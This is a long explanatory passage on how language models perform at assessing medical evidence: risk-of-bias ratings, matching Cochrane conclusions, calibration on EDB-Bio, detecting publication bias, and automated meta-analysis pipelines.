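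Some of these changes matter much more than others. One abstract reported that weekly doses of dulaglutide improved blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's output described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. It omitted the doses, the time limit and the null result, and added a claim about safety. A change from "was associated" to "is associated" also counts as a broad conclusion but would mislead few readers.

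Broadening a claim can also exaggerate a null result. One trial found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Overgeneralisation makes any single study look more conclusive than it is, whether its finding is positive or null. Because the published record contains more positive studies than null ones, the overall effect probably favours positive claims.

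### Judging whether a trial is weak

Badly run trials, such as those with poor randomisation, can also exaggerate benefits. Reviewers look for such problems with Cochrane's risk-of-bias tools. With the older tool, RoB 1, they rate several areas as low, unclear or high risk. With RoB 2, introduced in 2019, they first answer 22 detailed questions, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. Rules turn the answers into a rating for each of five domains, and the overall rating is generally that of the worst domain.

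Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, compared GPT-4o's ratings with those in Cochrane reviews for 75 trials, using RoB 1. The overall ratings matched in 50.7% of cases. Some matches would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Observed agreement was 50.7% and chance agreement was 37.1%, so kappa was (0.507 − 0.371) ÷ (1 − 0.371), or about 0.22. Adjusting for chance matters because the Cochrane reviewers had rated 53 of the 75 trials as high risk. A program that rated every trial high risk would have matched them 71% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

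GPT-4o was often too lenient. Of the 24 trials it rated as low risk, the reviewers had rated half as high risk. But it had only the methods section of each article, while the reviewers could use the whole article and the trial's protocol. It did better on randomisation alone, where it matched the reviewers in 78.7% of trials. When the researchers asked for every overall rating again, GPT-4o gave the same answer in 74.7% of cases.

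Human reviewers also disagree about these ratings. Rose and colleagues cite a range of 16% to 81% for agreement between human reviewers, but the 16% may be a kappa of 0.16 misreported as a percentage. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026) gives that kappa for RoB 2 in one of the studies Rose and colleagues cite. A kappa that low still means that even experienced reviewers agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

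Tests with RoB 2 also show where models go wrong. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet assess 40 trials, then compared its ratings with Cochrane's and with those of three trained reviewers, whose own kappa was 0.57. Claude took about 2 minutes per trial and the reviewers about 31. It answered 83% of the detailed questions correctly, but its overall ratings were less accurate. For the 20 trials that were assessed for the effect of following the treatment, Claude's overall rating was right 70% of the time, although the humans had rated all 20 as high risk. When the researchers applied RoB 2's rules to Claude's own answers, accuracy rose to 90%.

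Newer models have the same weakness. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked whether the ratings of 10 models followed from their own answers under RoB 2's rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro's domain ratings did so 87.6% of the time, but errors add up across the five domains in each assessment, and only 45.1% of its assessments were consistent throughout. That share was 29.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.8% for GPT-5.1. Enforcing the rules improved accuracy for every model, so it would be sensible to have the model answer the questions and ordinary software work out the rating.

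A model's ratings can follow the rules and still differ from those of human reviewers. The same study compared the models' ratings of individual areas under RoB 1 with those of experts. Even when it had found the passage the experts relied on, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the wrong rating 18.6% of the time, the lowest such rate among the 10 models.

*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared overall ratings from o3, a human panel and the original reviewers for 50 trials from published meta-analyses. The panel matched the original reviewers in 54% of trials, while o3 matched the panel in 46% and the original reviewers in 36%. Unlike GPT-4o in the study by Rose and colleagues, o3 was strict, rating 34% of the trials as high risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the original reviewers.

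In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) tested o3, DeepSeek v3, Grok 3 and Gemini Flash 2.0 on 200 trials and found that most of the models also raised concerns too readily. None retrieved publicly available protocols, even after identifying the registration numbers, though the researchers used only the basic chat mode. Without a protocol, a model can't tell whether an article reports the trial's planned outcome. Gandhi and colleagues let o3 browse the web, and it agreed with the panel on selective reporting more than the original reviewers did (kappa 0.37 compared with 0.22). The confidence intervals overlap widely, so o3 may not really have done better.

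GPT-5 came much closer to the human ratings. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 97 trials from one Cochrane review of mental health programmes. GPT-5's overall ratings agreed with the reviewers' at a kappa of about 0.8.

| Test | Model | Tool | Kappa between model and humans | Kappa between humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
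| Rose and colleagues | GPT-4o | RoB 1 | 0.22 | – |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Four models from 2025 | RoB 1, seven domains | 0.27 to 0.39 | – |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | The same four | RoB 2 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.15 to 0.20 in earlier research |
| Gandhi and colleagues | o3 | RoB 2 | 0.14 to 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-5 | RoB 2 | 0.78 to 0.81 | – |

The last two rows use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, but that can't explain such a large difference. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 0.42 to 0.47 on these trials, so the trials or the set-up probably made the task easier. The review came out in 2023, so its ratings may also have been in GPT-5's training data.

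GPT-5's reasons were weaker than its ratings. A second check found that, for about 35% of its answers, the passages retrieved from the trial report either did not support its reasons or contradicted them. GPT-5 also did this check, using only five passages per answer, and the share without support was larger when it had fewer passages. Some of the missing support may therefore have been elsewhere in the report.

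Some reviewers already use models to rate studies' risk of bias. *Efficacy and Safety of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients*, a systematic review from March 2026, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Microsoft Copilot for the first ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 then merged the ratings for humans to review. The researchers didn't measure how often the four systems agreed.

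## How models weigh studies that disagree

Trials of the same treatment often disagree, and a reviewer or a model has to combine them into one answer. The crudest method is vote counting, which means sorting the studies into those for and against the treatment and going with the majority. Five invented trials of the sleeping pill show how far the result can be from a weighted average.

| Trial | Extra sleep (minutes) | Standard error | Significant benefit? | Weight |
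|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 10 | Yes | 0.01 |
| B | 22 | 10 | Yes | 0.01 |
| C | 24 | 10 | Yes | 0.01 |
| D | 25 | 10 | Yes | 0.01 |
| E | −1 | 2 | No | 0.25 |

A vote count favors the pill four to one. But trial E is much larger than the others, so its standard error is a fifth of theirs and its weight is 25 times as great. The pooled estimate is 0.67 ÷ 0.29, or 2.3 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 6, which shows no clear benefit.

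Counting can also miss a real effect. If five trials each find 9 extra minutes with a standard error of 6, none of them is significant, so all five count against the pill. Pooling them gives the same 9 minutes but reduces the standard error to 2.7 and the p-value to below 0.001.

Weighting has a complication of its own. The first calculation assumes that the pill has the same true effect in all five trials. When true effects seem to vary, reviewers often use a random-effects model, which changes the weights to

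1 ÷ (standard error² + τ²),

where τ² is the variance of the true effects. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which trains neural networks to carry out simulated meta-analyses, describes the same weighting. For the five trials, a common method puts τ² at about 218. That swamps the standard errors, so trial E now counts only 1.4 times as much as each small trial, and the pooled estimate jumps to 16.7 minutes.

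The random-effects model therefore gives the same result as the vote. That is reasonable if the pill works better in the kind of patients the small trials recruited, but not if other small trials went unpublished because they found no effect.

Neither method considers how well each trial was run. Reviewers usually account for trial quality when they rate the certainty of the evidence, meaning how far the body of evidence can be trusted. The widely used GRADE scale rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, indirect evidence or suspected publication bias. A careful review of the five trials might conclude that the pill may add some sleep, but with very low certainty.

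### Tools that display a tally

Some AI search tools show what looks like a vote among studies. According to Clarkson University's *Consensus Tips 1* (2026), Consensus answers yes/no questions with a visual "meter" of yes, mixed, possibly and no. If each paper counts once, the meter would show 80% yes for the five sleeping-pill trials. It isn't clear whether Consensus gives larger or better studies more weight in the meter.

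Le Roy (2025) reports in *Consensus.app now has a consensus meter* that a newer version gives details of the methods, age, journal and impact of the papers behind each position. These details could help a reader notice that the only "no" comes from the largest trial, but showing them is not the same as weighting papers by them. Aaron Tay, who reviewed Consensus in 2025, expected the meter to appeal to undergraduates "for all its methodological faults". Users should probably treat it as a count of papers, which doesn't measure the size of an effect.

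Other systems calculate a weighted average. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), an AI agent system for meta-analysis, produces a random-effects estimate and repeats the calculation with each study left out in turn. In one of its analyses, the effect stayed between about 0.13 and 0.16 whichever study was left out. The same check would expose the problem with the sleeping-pill trials, because dropping trial E moves the first pooled estimate from 2.3 minutes to 23.

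### Reaching a reviewer's conclusion from the same studies

General chatbots usually answer in prose, so a user can't see how much weight they gave each study. Researchers can still give a model the studies behind a published review and check whether it reaches the same conclusion. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) introduced MedEvidence, a test of this kind with 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews.

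Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than another. The model receives the studies the reviewers used, as full text where the licence allows and otherwise as abstracts. It chooses one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. The researchers kept a question only if studies with usable numbers made up at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis.

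The 24 models tested were all from 2025 or earlier. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of its answers correct, and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. Models that reason at length before answering did not do consistently better, and extra medical training mostly made models worse. Most of the best models did slightly better with full text than with only abstracts. DeepSeek R1, for example, scored 4.8 percentage points higher.

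Every model did poorly when the correct answer was "uncertain effect". The models rarely chose it and often confused it with "no difference". These answers have very different meanings for a patient, since "no difference" implies the treatments work about equally well, while "uncertain effect" means the studies can't settle the question.

In one question, models had to compare daily Covid testing with ten days of isolation for people exposed at school. The only trial found a ratio of 0.96 for symptomatic infections, with a confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.22, so daily testing could have cut these infections by as much as 25% or raised them by as much as 22%. Staff test results were also missing from 24% of the isolation schools and 17% of the testing schools. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect uncertain, but DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", and none of the other models answered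 correctly either.

All 24 models also failed a question about whether drains prevent lymphocysts, which are pockets of fluid that can form after surgery. DeepSeek V3 identified the conflict between the two studies and answered "uncertain effect" without pooling their results. The reviewers had pooled them and found no significant difference.

Every model also got a question about methylphenidate for fatigue wrong. Its only source was a trial in people with Parkinson's disease, and the reviewers had concluded that there was no difference between the drug and the placebo. DeepSeek V3 inferred that the drug worked better because fatigue had fallen significantly with the drug but not with the placebo. That doesn't follow, because one group's improvement can be just above the threshold for significance and the other's just below it, even when the two improvements are almost the same.

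### When the sources don't support the review's conclusion

Polzak and colleagues also examined how accuracy depended on whether the individual studies agreed with the reviewers' conclusion. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies agreed with that conclusion and 41% of the time when none did. The researchers take this as a sign that models, unlike human experts, struggle to evaluate evidence critically and stay sceptical.

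The comparison is partly circular, however, because DeepSeek V3 itself decided which answer each study supported, by answering the question from that study alone. The questions with no agreement are therefore ones it had already answered wrongly from each source separately, whatever the reason. Disagreement between studies also can't be the whole problem, because no model reached 60% on questions with only one source.

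The 41% is also better than it looks, because a majority vote among DeepSeek V3's own single-study answers would have been wrong on every one of those questions. So the model must have been doing more than counting votes at least some of the time.

Accuracy also rose with the certainty of the evidence, but the scoring may explain some of this. If a review concluded that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome, the correct answer was "lower". Cochrane reviewers typically use "may" when certainty is low, so a model that answered "uncertain effect" would be marked wrong.

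The researchers then tried a more detailed prompt, which told the model to act as a Cochrane review author. For each study, the model had to describe the design and participants, assign a level of evidence from a table and summarise the findings. It then answered the question from these summaries. This helped the five weakest models but hurt several of the strongest, including DeepSeek V3, whose performance dropped by nearly 20%. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence.

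The prompt may have backfired because the summaries left out numbers the model needed. The prompt's table of evidence levels also ranks studies mainly by design, placing randomised trials above observational studies and expert opinion. This helps little with trials A to E, which are all randomised and differ mainly in size.

### Following abstracts with reversed findings

MedEvidence used genuine studies, while *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested what happens when the studies are not genuine. The researchers asked seven models to write the conclusion of each of 81 medical meta-analyses published between 2018 and 2025. In some runs a model had only the meta-analysis's title, and in others it also had the abstracts of the included studies, typically about 11. A panel of three language models scored how well each result matched the published conclusion, from 0 to 5.

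In one version of the test, a language model first rewrote the abstracts to reverse their findings. The table shows the average scores of four of the seven models.

| Model | Title only | Title only, answered in steps | Real abstracts | Reversed abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.10 | 2.90 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 2.00 | 2.70 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 1.80 | 2.17 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
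| Gemma 27B | 1.60 | 1.77 | 2.58 | 0.98 |

A score of 3 means the main finding is right but details are missing, and a score of 1 means the conclusion is substantially different. Every model scored about 1 with reversed abstracts. Ha and colleagues call this a "critical, universal vulnerability" because the models turned false evidence into coherent but false conclusions.

It is debatable whether this counts as a failure. The models were instructed to rely strictly on the supplied text and not to introduce outside knowledge. The rewritten findings had to be medically plausible, and every abstract in a set was reversed, so no genuine abstract contradicted them. A person who followed the same instructions would have reached the same false conclusions. Each answer was also scored against the original conclusion, so a model that summarised the reversed abstracts more faithfully should have scored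 lower.

However, when Gemini 2.5 Flash worked in steps, it scored nearly as well from the title alone as with the real abstracts. It often had rough knowledge of the field's findings, and someone asking about a treatment would want to know that the documents contradict that knowledge.

But a model that rejected any evidence that conflicted with its training could preserve publication bias. If it had learned about ego depletion mostly from the early papers, for example, it might dismiss the 23-laboratory replication that corrected them. It would be better for a model to report the documents' findings and add that other evidence conflicts with them. The instructions in MedMeta did not allow such a warning.

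They also told the models to look for the "central, affirmative findings", which could steer a summary away from null results. A user who asks a chatbot for the "key findings" of a set of papers may be doing something similar.

The study also shows that some automatic checks would miss a reversed conclusion. On BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's conclusions scored 0.855 when they came from real abstracts and 0.845 when they came from reversed ones. Opposite conclusions can share most of their words, as "the drug reduces pain" and "the drug does not reduce pain" do.

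### Asking a model how strong the evidence is

A user could also ask the model directly how good the evidence is. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tried this with 22 open models of up to 70 billion parameters. Each model read short medical claims and rated the evidence for each claim as high, moderate, low or very low.

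The median model matched the assigned grade 22.2% of the time, slightly less than the 25% expected from picking one of the four grades at random. Giving the models eight graded examples didn't help. The stated grades also had almost no correlation with the assigned ones (−0.03).

Tayebi Arasteh then looked at the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A simple classifier trained on these activations got 47.1% of the grades right, and its scores had a correlation of 0.34 with the assigned grades. This suggests that the activations contained information about evidence strength that was missing from the models' output.

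The accuracy figure is less impressive than it seems, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims were graded "low" and a program that always answered "low" would have been right 48.5% of the time. The correlation is better evidence that the activations contain something useful, since always giving the same answer can't produce a correlation.

Most of what the activations captured about a claim's grade turned out to be vocabulary. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim predicted grades better than the one trained on activations. Tayebi Arasteh compared them by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen claim with a given grade higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged across grades, the word-based classifier reached 0.79 and the median model's activations reached 0.72. Combining the two did worse than using words alone.

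The signal also failed to transfer between grading systems. The claims came from three systems, and a classifier trained on two of them scored about 0.52 on the third. It had apparently learned how particular sources tend to word claims with certain grades. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the clearest signal, which would be odd if the signal reflected an understanding of medical evidence.

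The task may have been close to impossible, because the models saw only a sentence or so about each finding. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, a database of randomised trials, and their grades depended on how each trial's risk-of-bias score compared with those of other trials in the collection. A human expert couldn't tell from "the drug reduced pain" whether the trial had been properly randomised. The result is a good reason to ignore the grade an open model gives to a claim on its own, but it doesn't show how well models grade studies they can read.

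### Ranking hypotheses and stating probabilities

The most recent test of how models weigh evidence comes from biology. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, introduced a benchmark called EDB-Bio. It covers three types of research:

- how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells
- which genes cancer cells need in order to grow
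- which genetic variants are associated with human traits

Each question contains a hypothesis, such as "drug D increases the activity of gene G in cell line C", and up to 16 experimental results, some highly relevant and others deliberately unrelated. The model outputs the probability that a hidden experiment supports the hypothesis. The hidden experiment supports it in half of the test questions.

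Igoe and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Both ranked hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of about 0.75 and 0.74. But their probabilities were poor when measured by the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the experiment supports the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25. Both models did worse than that.

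| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | – |
| Qwen3, no extra training | 0.66 | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.74 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.75 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, stating a probability | 0.77 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, classifier version | 0.82 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

Ibis0 refers to versions of Qwen3, an open 30-billion-parameter model, that Igoe and colleagues trained on this task. The models in the Qwen3 and first Ibis0 rows answered without reasoning first.

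The last column shows the results after the researchers adjusted each model's probabilities with a formula fitted to past outcomes. The adjustment hardly changed the ranking of hypotheses but removed most of the excess error from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so their main problem was the scale of their probabilities. The correction requires a set of questions with known answers, which someone asking a chatbot about a new topic won't have.

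### Underconfidence

Igoe and colleagues describe the models as underconfident because the probabilities the models gave were too low on average. This appears to contradict Polzak and colleagues, who found models too ready to commit to an answer.

Part of the explanation is that the two studies use "confidence" in different senses. In EDB-Bio, a model is underconfident if hypotheses it gives a 5% chance turn out to be true 30% of the time. In everyday language, that model is overconfident that the hypotheses are false. A model can therefore give low probabilities in one test and still rarely answer "uncertain effect" in the other.

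The low probabilities may also have been reasonable outside the test. Only about 9% of the results in the drug dataset are significant, and cancer cells depend on the gene in only about 10% of the gene and cell-line pairs. The researchers raised the share of supported hypotheses to 50% by choosing which ones to include. A model that assigned low probabilities to most such hypotheses would therefore have fit the original data but underestimated how many were supported in the test.

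The results for genetic variants, the third type of research, fit this explanation. The catalogue of variants contains almost nothing but significant associations, so there is less reason for a model to start from a low probability. Claude Opus 5's stated probabilities were off by an average of 8 percentage points for variants, compared with 33 for drugs and 31 for gene dependence. Telling models to start from a probability of 50% improved their calibration a little but made them worse at ranking hypotheses.

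This matters for publication bias because a run of positive papers may have less effect on the answers of a model that starts out sceptical. But EDB-Bio doesn't show that this scepticism carries over to questions about treatments, and the high ratings models gave to spun abstracts suggest that it doesn't.

### Overreacting to single results

Igoe and colleagues also revealed the evidence one result at a time to see how much each one changed the model's answer. They measured these changes in odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. If a model multiplies the odds by some factor, later outcomes should justify a change of that size. The researchers summarised this with a slope, β:

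justified factor = (model's factor)^β.

A β of 1 means the model's changes are the right size on average, and a lower value means they are too large. Qwen3 without extra training had a β of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning first. If a result led it to multiply the odds by 10, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only 1.35. For example, it might go from 20% to 71% when it should have moved to about 25%.

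Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also overreacted, but less than this. Some of the apparent overreaction is noise, because a model can give slightly different probabilities each time it answers the same question. These random changes are unrelated to the outcome and pull β towards zero.

Claude Opus 5 reacted strongly to single results but learned little from them overall. After 16 results, it had multiplied the odds it assigned to the correct answer by an average of only 1.4, the smallest gain of any model tested. It also gave a lot of weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects across all genes, sometimes more than to direct measurements of the gene in question.

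A chatbot that behaved this way with clinical trials could give quite different answers depending on which trial it had just read. If it read trials A to D first, it might become nearly certain that the pill works, then lose much of that confidence after trial E. Leon and Kudelka found that AI searches often return different papers each time, so overreaction could make the final answer less stable too.

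### Training on proper scoring rules

Igoe and colleagues reduced these errors by training Qwen3 with proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it really has reason to believe. The Brier score has this property. If a hypothesis has a true probability q and the model states p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

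The second term doesn't depend on the model's answer, so the penalty is smallest when p = q. A model that exaggerates in either direction loses points on average.

For the version that states a probability, the training cut the error from 0.334 to 0.193 and raised β to 0.89, the closest to 1 of any model. The classifier version, which produces a number directly instead of writing one, was the best at ranking hypotheses, and it still beat Claude Opus 5 after the researchers rescaled every model's probabilities. However, the classifier's β was only 0.41, so a model can make good final forecasts while reacting too strongly to individual results.

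The gains were much smaller when the researchers trained the classifier on two of the three research areas and tested it on the third. It kept between 26% and 70% of the improvement in Brier score. It kept most of the improvement in calibration but almost none in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Even the calibration may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses in each area were true. A model trained this way on drug experiments might therefore give sensible-looking probabilities about education research without being any better at judging which education programmes work.

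### Studies that are not there

None of these tests measures how a model responds to missing studies. In MedEvidence, the correct answer is the conclusion that reviewers drew from the studies they found. A model with a perfect score would therefore inherit any publication bias that the reviewers hadn't corrected. MedMeta has the same limit, and its instructions prohibited the models from commenting on whether the evidence supplied was complete. Tayebi Arasteh's models received no sets of studies.

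EDB-Bio comes closest to testing how models handle publication bias, because the catalogue of genetic associations it draws on leaves out most non-significant results. When Igoe and colleagues tried to assemble sets of weak evidence from the catalogue, they ran short of relevant null results and filled the gaps largely with unrelated ones. But they scored the models on the results shown and didn't test whether the models detected that null results were scarce.

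Trials A to D show why the omission matters. If the pill really adds 2.3 minutes of sleep, only about 4% of trials that small would find a significant benefit, so producing four such results would take about 95 trials. Either the pill works much better in small trials, or the teams p-hacked their results, or dozens of trials are missing. A model could read all five abstracts perfectly and weight them by the textbook formula without checking which explanation is right.

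## Whether AI can detect and correct publication bias

An AI tool could reduce publication bias in a summary by detecting signs that studies are missing, running a statistical correction, or finding the missing results. These tasks need different abilities. A model that misreads a chart may still run the right software, but neither reading charts nor running software will find a trial whose results are only in a registry.

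### Judging funnel plots

In *Leveraging AI for Meta‐Analysis*, Xing, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models detect publication bias in a funnel plot. They simulated meta-analyses of 15, 30, 50 or 75 studies of a treatment that has no effect. They used four levels of bias, removing some studies with unfavourable results at three levels and none at the fourth. They then showed the plots to GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 Vision, two 2024 models that can read images, and asked whether publication bias was present. The prompt explained funnel plots and told the models to look for asymmetry, gaps and larger effects in small studies.

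Each model judged each plot five times, and the researchers counted the model as right on a plot only if all five replies were identical and correct. In a second version, the models also received every study's effect size and standard error.

| Model and input | Right on biased plots (sensitivity) | Right on unbiased plots (specificity) | Warnings that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plot only | 40% | 64% | 77% |
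| GPT-4o, plot and numbers | 43% | 64% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, plot only | 53% | 48% | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, plot and numbers | 48% | 52% | 75% |

Three quarters of the simulated meta-analyses were biased, so random warnings would be right 75% of the time. GPT-4o's warnings had a precision of 77%, only slightly better than chance. It flagged 40% of the biased plots and 36% of the unbiased ones, which works out to 30 correct warnings and 9 false ones per 100 plots. When it reported no bias, it was right 26% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

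Larger meta-analyses didn't help. With 15 studies, GPT-4o correctly classified 53% of the severely biased plots and 47% of the unbiased ones. With 75 studies, the figures were 19% and 84%. It seems to have become more likely to answer "no bias" as the number of studies grew, whether or not any were missing.

Requiring five identical replies gives the models lower scores than asking once would. If a model is right 83% of the time and its errors are random, all five replies will be right for only 0.83⁵, or 39%, of plots. A model's errors on the same plot probably aren't fully random, since it is shown the same dots each time. But the published scores don't separate wrong answers from inconsistent ones, and some of the nine false warnings above may have been cases where the five replies disagreed.

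It is also unclear how much bias the plots showed. The treatment had no effect, so removing the studies with the highest two-sided p-values, or the smallest effects in either direction, would thin out the middle of the funnel and leave it symmetrical. A model that correctly reported no asymmetry would then have been marked wrong. Xing and colleagues also describe removing negative results, which would make the plot asymmetrical. Even their "severe" setting removed only a quarter of the studies, while two thirds of the trials in the worked example went unpublished.

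*Z-Curve Plot* (2025) gives an example of publication bias that is hard to detect. It simulates 300 studies, of which publication bias removes 118. The funnel plot of the remaining 182 shows no clear asymmetry, and Egger's test gives a p-value of 0.21. A person or model inspecting that plot carefully would have little reason to suspect that more than a third of the studies were missing.

Some of the plots in the GPT-4o experiment must have been lopsided, because the traditional tests detected bias. Xing and colleagues group Egger's test, a rank test and trim-and-fill together, and report that they detected about 15% of the biased meta-analyses with 15 studies, 40% with 30, and 70% to 80% with 50 or 75. The models detected about half of the biased ones with 15 studies, which the researchers present as an advantage. However, both models also failed to recognize more than half of the unbiased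 plots of that size as unbiased, while the traditional tests gave fewer false alarms.

The article also states that the models reached 70% to 80% accuracy in the larger meta-analyses. This contradicts its own results for GPT-4o, which was right about only 19% to 23% of the 75-study plots with severe or moderate bias.

The researchers then tested the models on the antidepressant trials that Turner and colleagues had collected from the FDA. GPT-4o reported publication bias, while Llama 3.2 Vision reported none until it was also given the numbers. GPT-4o's answer was correct, but it provides hardly any evidence of bias because the model reports bias almost as often for unbiased plots as for biased ones.

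People also struggle to detect publication bias. Xing and colleagues cite studies in which researchers who judged funnel plots by eye did no better than chance, and surveys showing that fewer than 15% of recent healthcare meta-analyses run a formal test for publication bias. More than half apply asymmetry tests where statistical guidance advises against them. A tool that ran suitable tests every time would therefore improve on common practice, even if its model couldn't read a funnel plot. GPT-4o received enough numbers to calculate Egger's test, but its task was only to answer "present" or "absent".

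### Pipelines that run the tests

AutoSynthesis and a similar system described in *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) use language models for the reading and writing and ordinary software for the calculations.

| Stage | AutoSynthesis | meta-pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Model writes a protocol, which the user can edit | Person sets the question and criteria |
| Search | arXiv, Semantic Scholar, CrossRef, OSF Preprints, PubMed | PubMed and Scopus by default, after an expert checks the search |
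| Selection | Simple filter, then a model reads the full text | Model screens twice, and a person settles disagreements |
| Extraction | One model extracts results and another checks them against the article | Model extracts results, and a person reviews flagged items |
| Pooling | The developers' own Python code | Established R packages (meta and metafor) |
| Publication bias | Funnel plot, Egger's test, trim-and-fill | Funnel plot, Egger's or Peters' test, trim-and-fill, with a warning below 10 studies |
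| Interpretation | Model writes the report | Model drafts, and a person decides on evidence certainty and clinical meaning |
| Validation | Detailed comparison with one human meta-analysis | None yet |

AutoSynthesis was tested mainly on the question of whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than people's. GPT-5.4 mini did the reading, and a complete run took about half an hour and cost about $1.50. The developers compared the result with a human meta-analysis by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, which shares two authors with *AutoSynthesis*.

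| | Human meta-analysis | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies included | 7 | 8 |
| Effect sizes | 12 | 20 |
| Pooled effect | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.05 to 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.23 |
| Egger's test (p-value) | 0.018 | 0.006 |

The developers call the conclusions broadly similar because the estimates differ by less than 0.20. That standard is generous, since the human reviewers found no clear difference between models and people, while the automated analysis found that models were significantly more persuasive. The 0.12 gap between the estimates is also as large as the entire publication bias in the worked example.

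Part of the gap may come from counting the same experiments twice. Two of the included papers, both by Bai, have very similar titles, cover the same topics (a smoking ban, an assault weapons ban and a set of several policies) and used the same models. They look like a preprint and the journal version of one paper, and together they supply six of the 20 effect sizes. Searching preprint servers can reduce publication bias, but only if the tool can detect when two documents report the same study.

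The system also dropped 11 of the 19 papers it had judged eligible, because they lacked usable numbers or the system couldn't extract them. This could make publication bias worse if authors report null results in less detail, for example by writing only that a difference "was not significant". The developers don't compare the results of the dropped papers with those of the papers they kept.

Trim-and-fill is the system's only publication-bias check that produces a corrected estimate, and *AutoSynthesis* doesn't report its result for this test. The prompt asking a model to interpret the checks includes the p-value from Egger's test, the number of studies trim-and-fill added and an overall risk rating, but not the corrected effect. A user could therefore read that bias is likely without learning how much it might have changed the estimate.

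The comparison couldn't have shown whether the correction works anyway, because Hölbling and colleagues had not adjusted their own average for publication bias.

Lin and Yeh acknowledge that they have no validation data and say they are now trying to reproduce published Cochrane reviews. Their design still has some sensible safeguards. Software copies the estimates directly from the R output into the manuscript, so the model cannot invent them. Another step scans the draft for 12 kinds of overclaiming, such as treating a lack of evidence as proof of no effect. When a model suggests a GRADE rating, it must consider publication bias among other factors, and a person must approve the result.

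A larger system has the same gap. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to combine 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on how well people perform with AI. The agents repeat the analysis on a schedule as new papers appear. People working with AI did better than people working alone, with an average effect size of 0.53, but the funnel plot for this comparison was asymmetric.

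The protocol excludes preprints, working papers and theses, so updates will add newer published studies but not unpublished ones. The system also finds papers by following citations to and from those it has already included. This could favour positive results, since researchers cite them more often.

In both the human persuasion review and the AutoAnalysis project, the funnel plot showed signs of asymmetry but trim-and-fill added no studies. Hölbling and colleagues concluded that the risk of publication bias was low, while Vaccaro and colleagues wrote that the trim-and-fill result was not conclusive. The second interpretation is safer, because the method is designed to detect missing studies with extreme low results and can miss other patterns. A model that writes up these checks has to make the same judgement, and nobody seems to have tested how well models do this.

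### Why working software is not enough

Running a program still has advantages over asking a model to judge a picture. The program gives the same answer for the same numbers, other people can repeat the calculation, and statisticians have measured its error rates in simulations. These advantages are clearest for packages such as metafor, which many researchers have used and checked. The AutoSynthesis developers wrote their own versions of Egger's test and trim-and-fill, so users need evidence that the new code matches the established methods.

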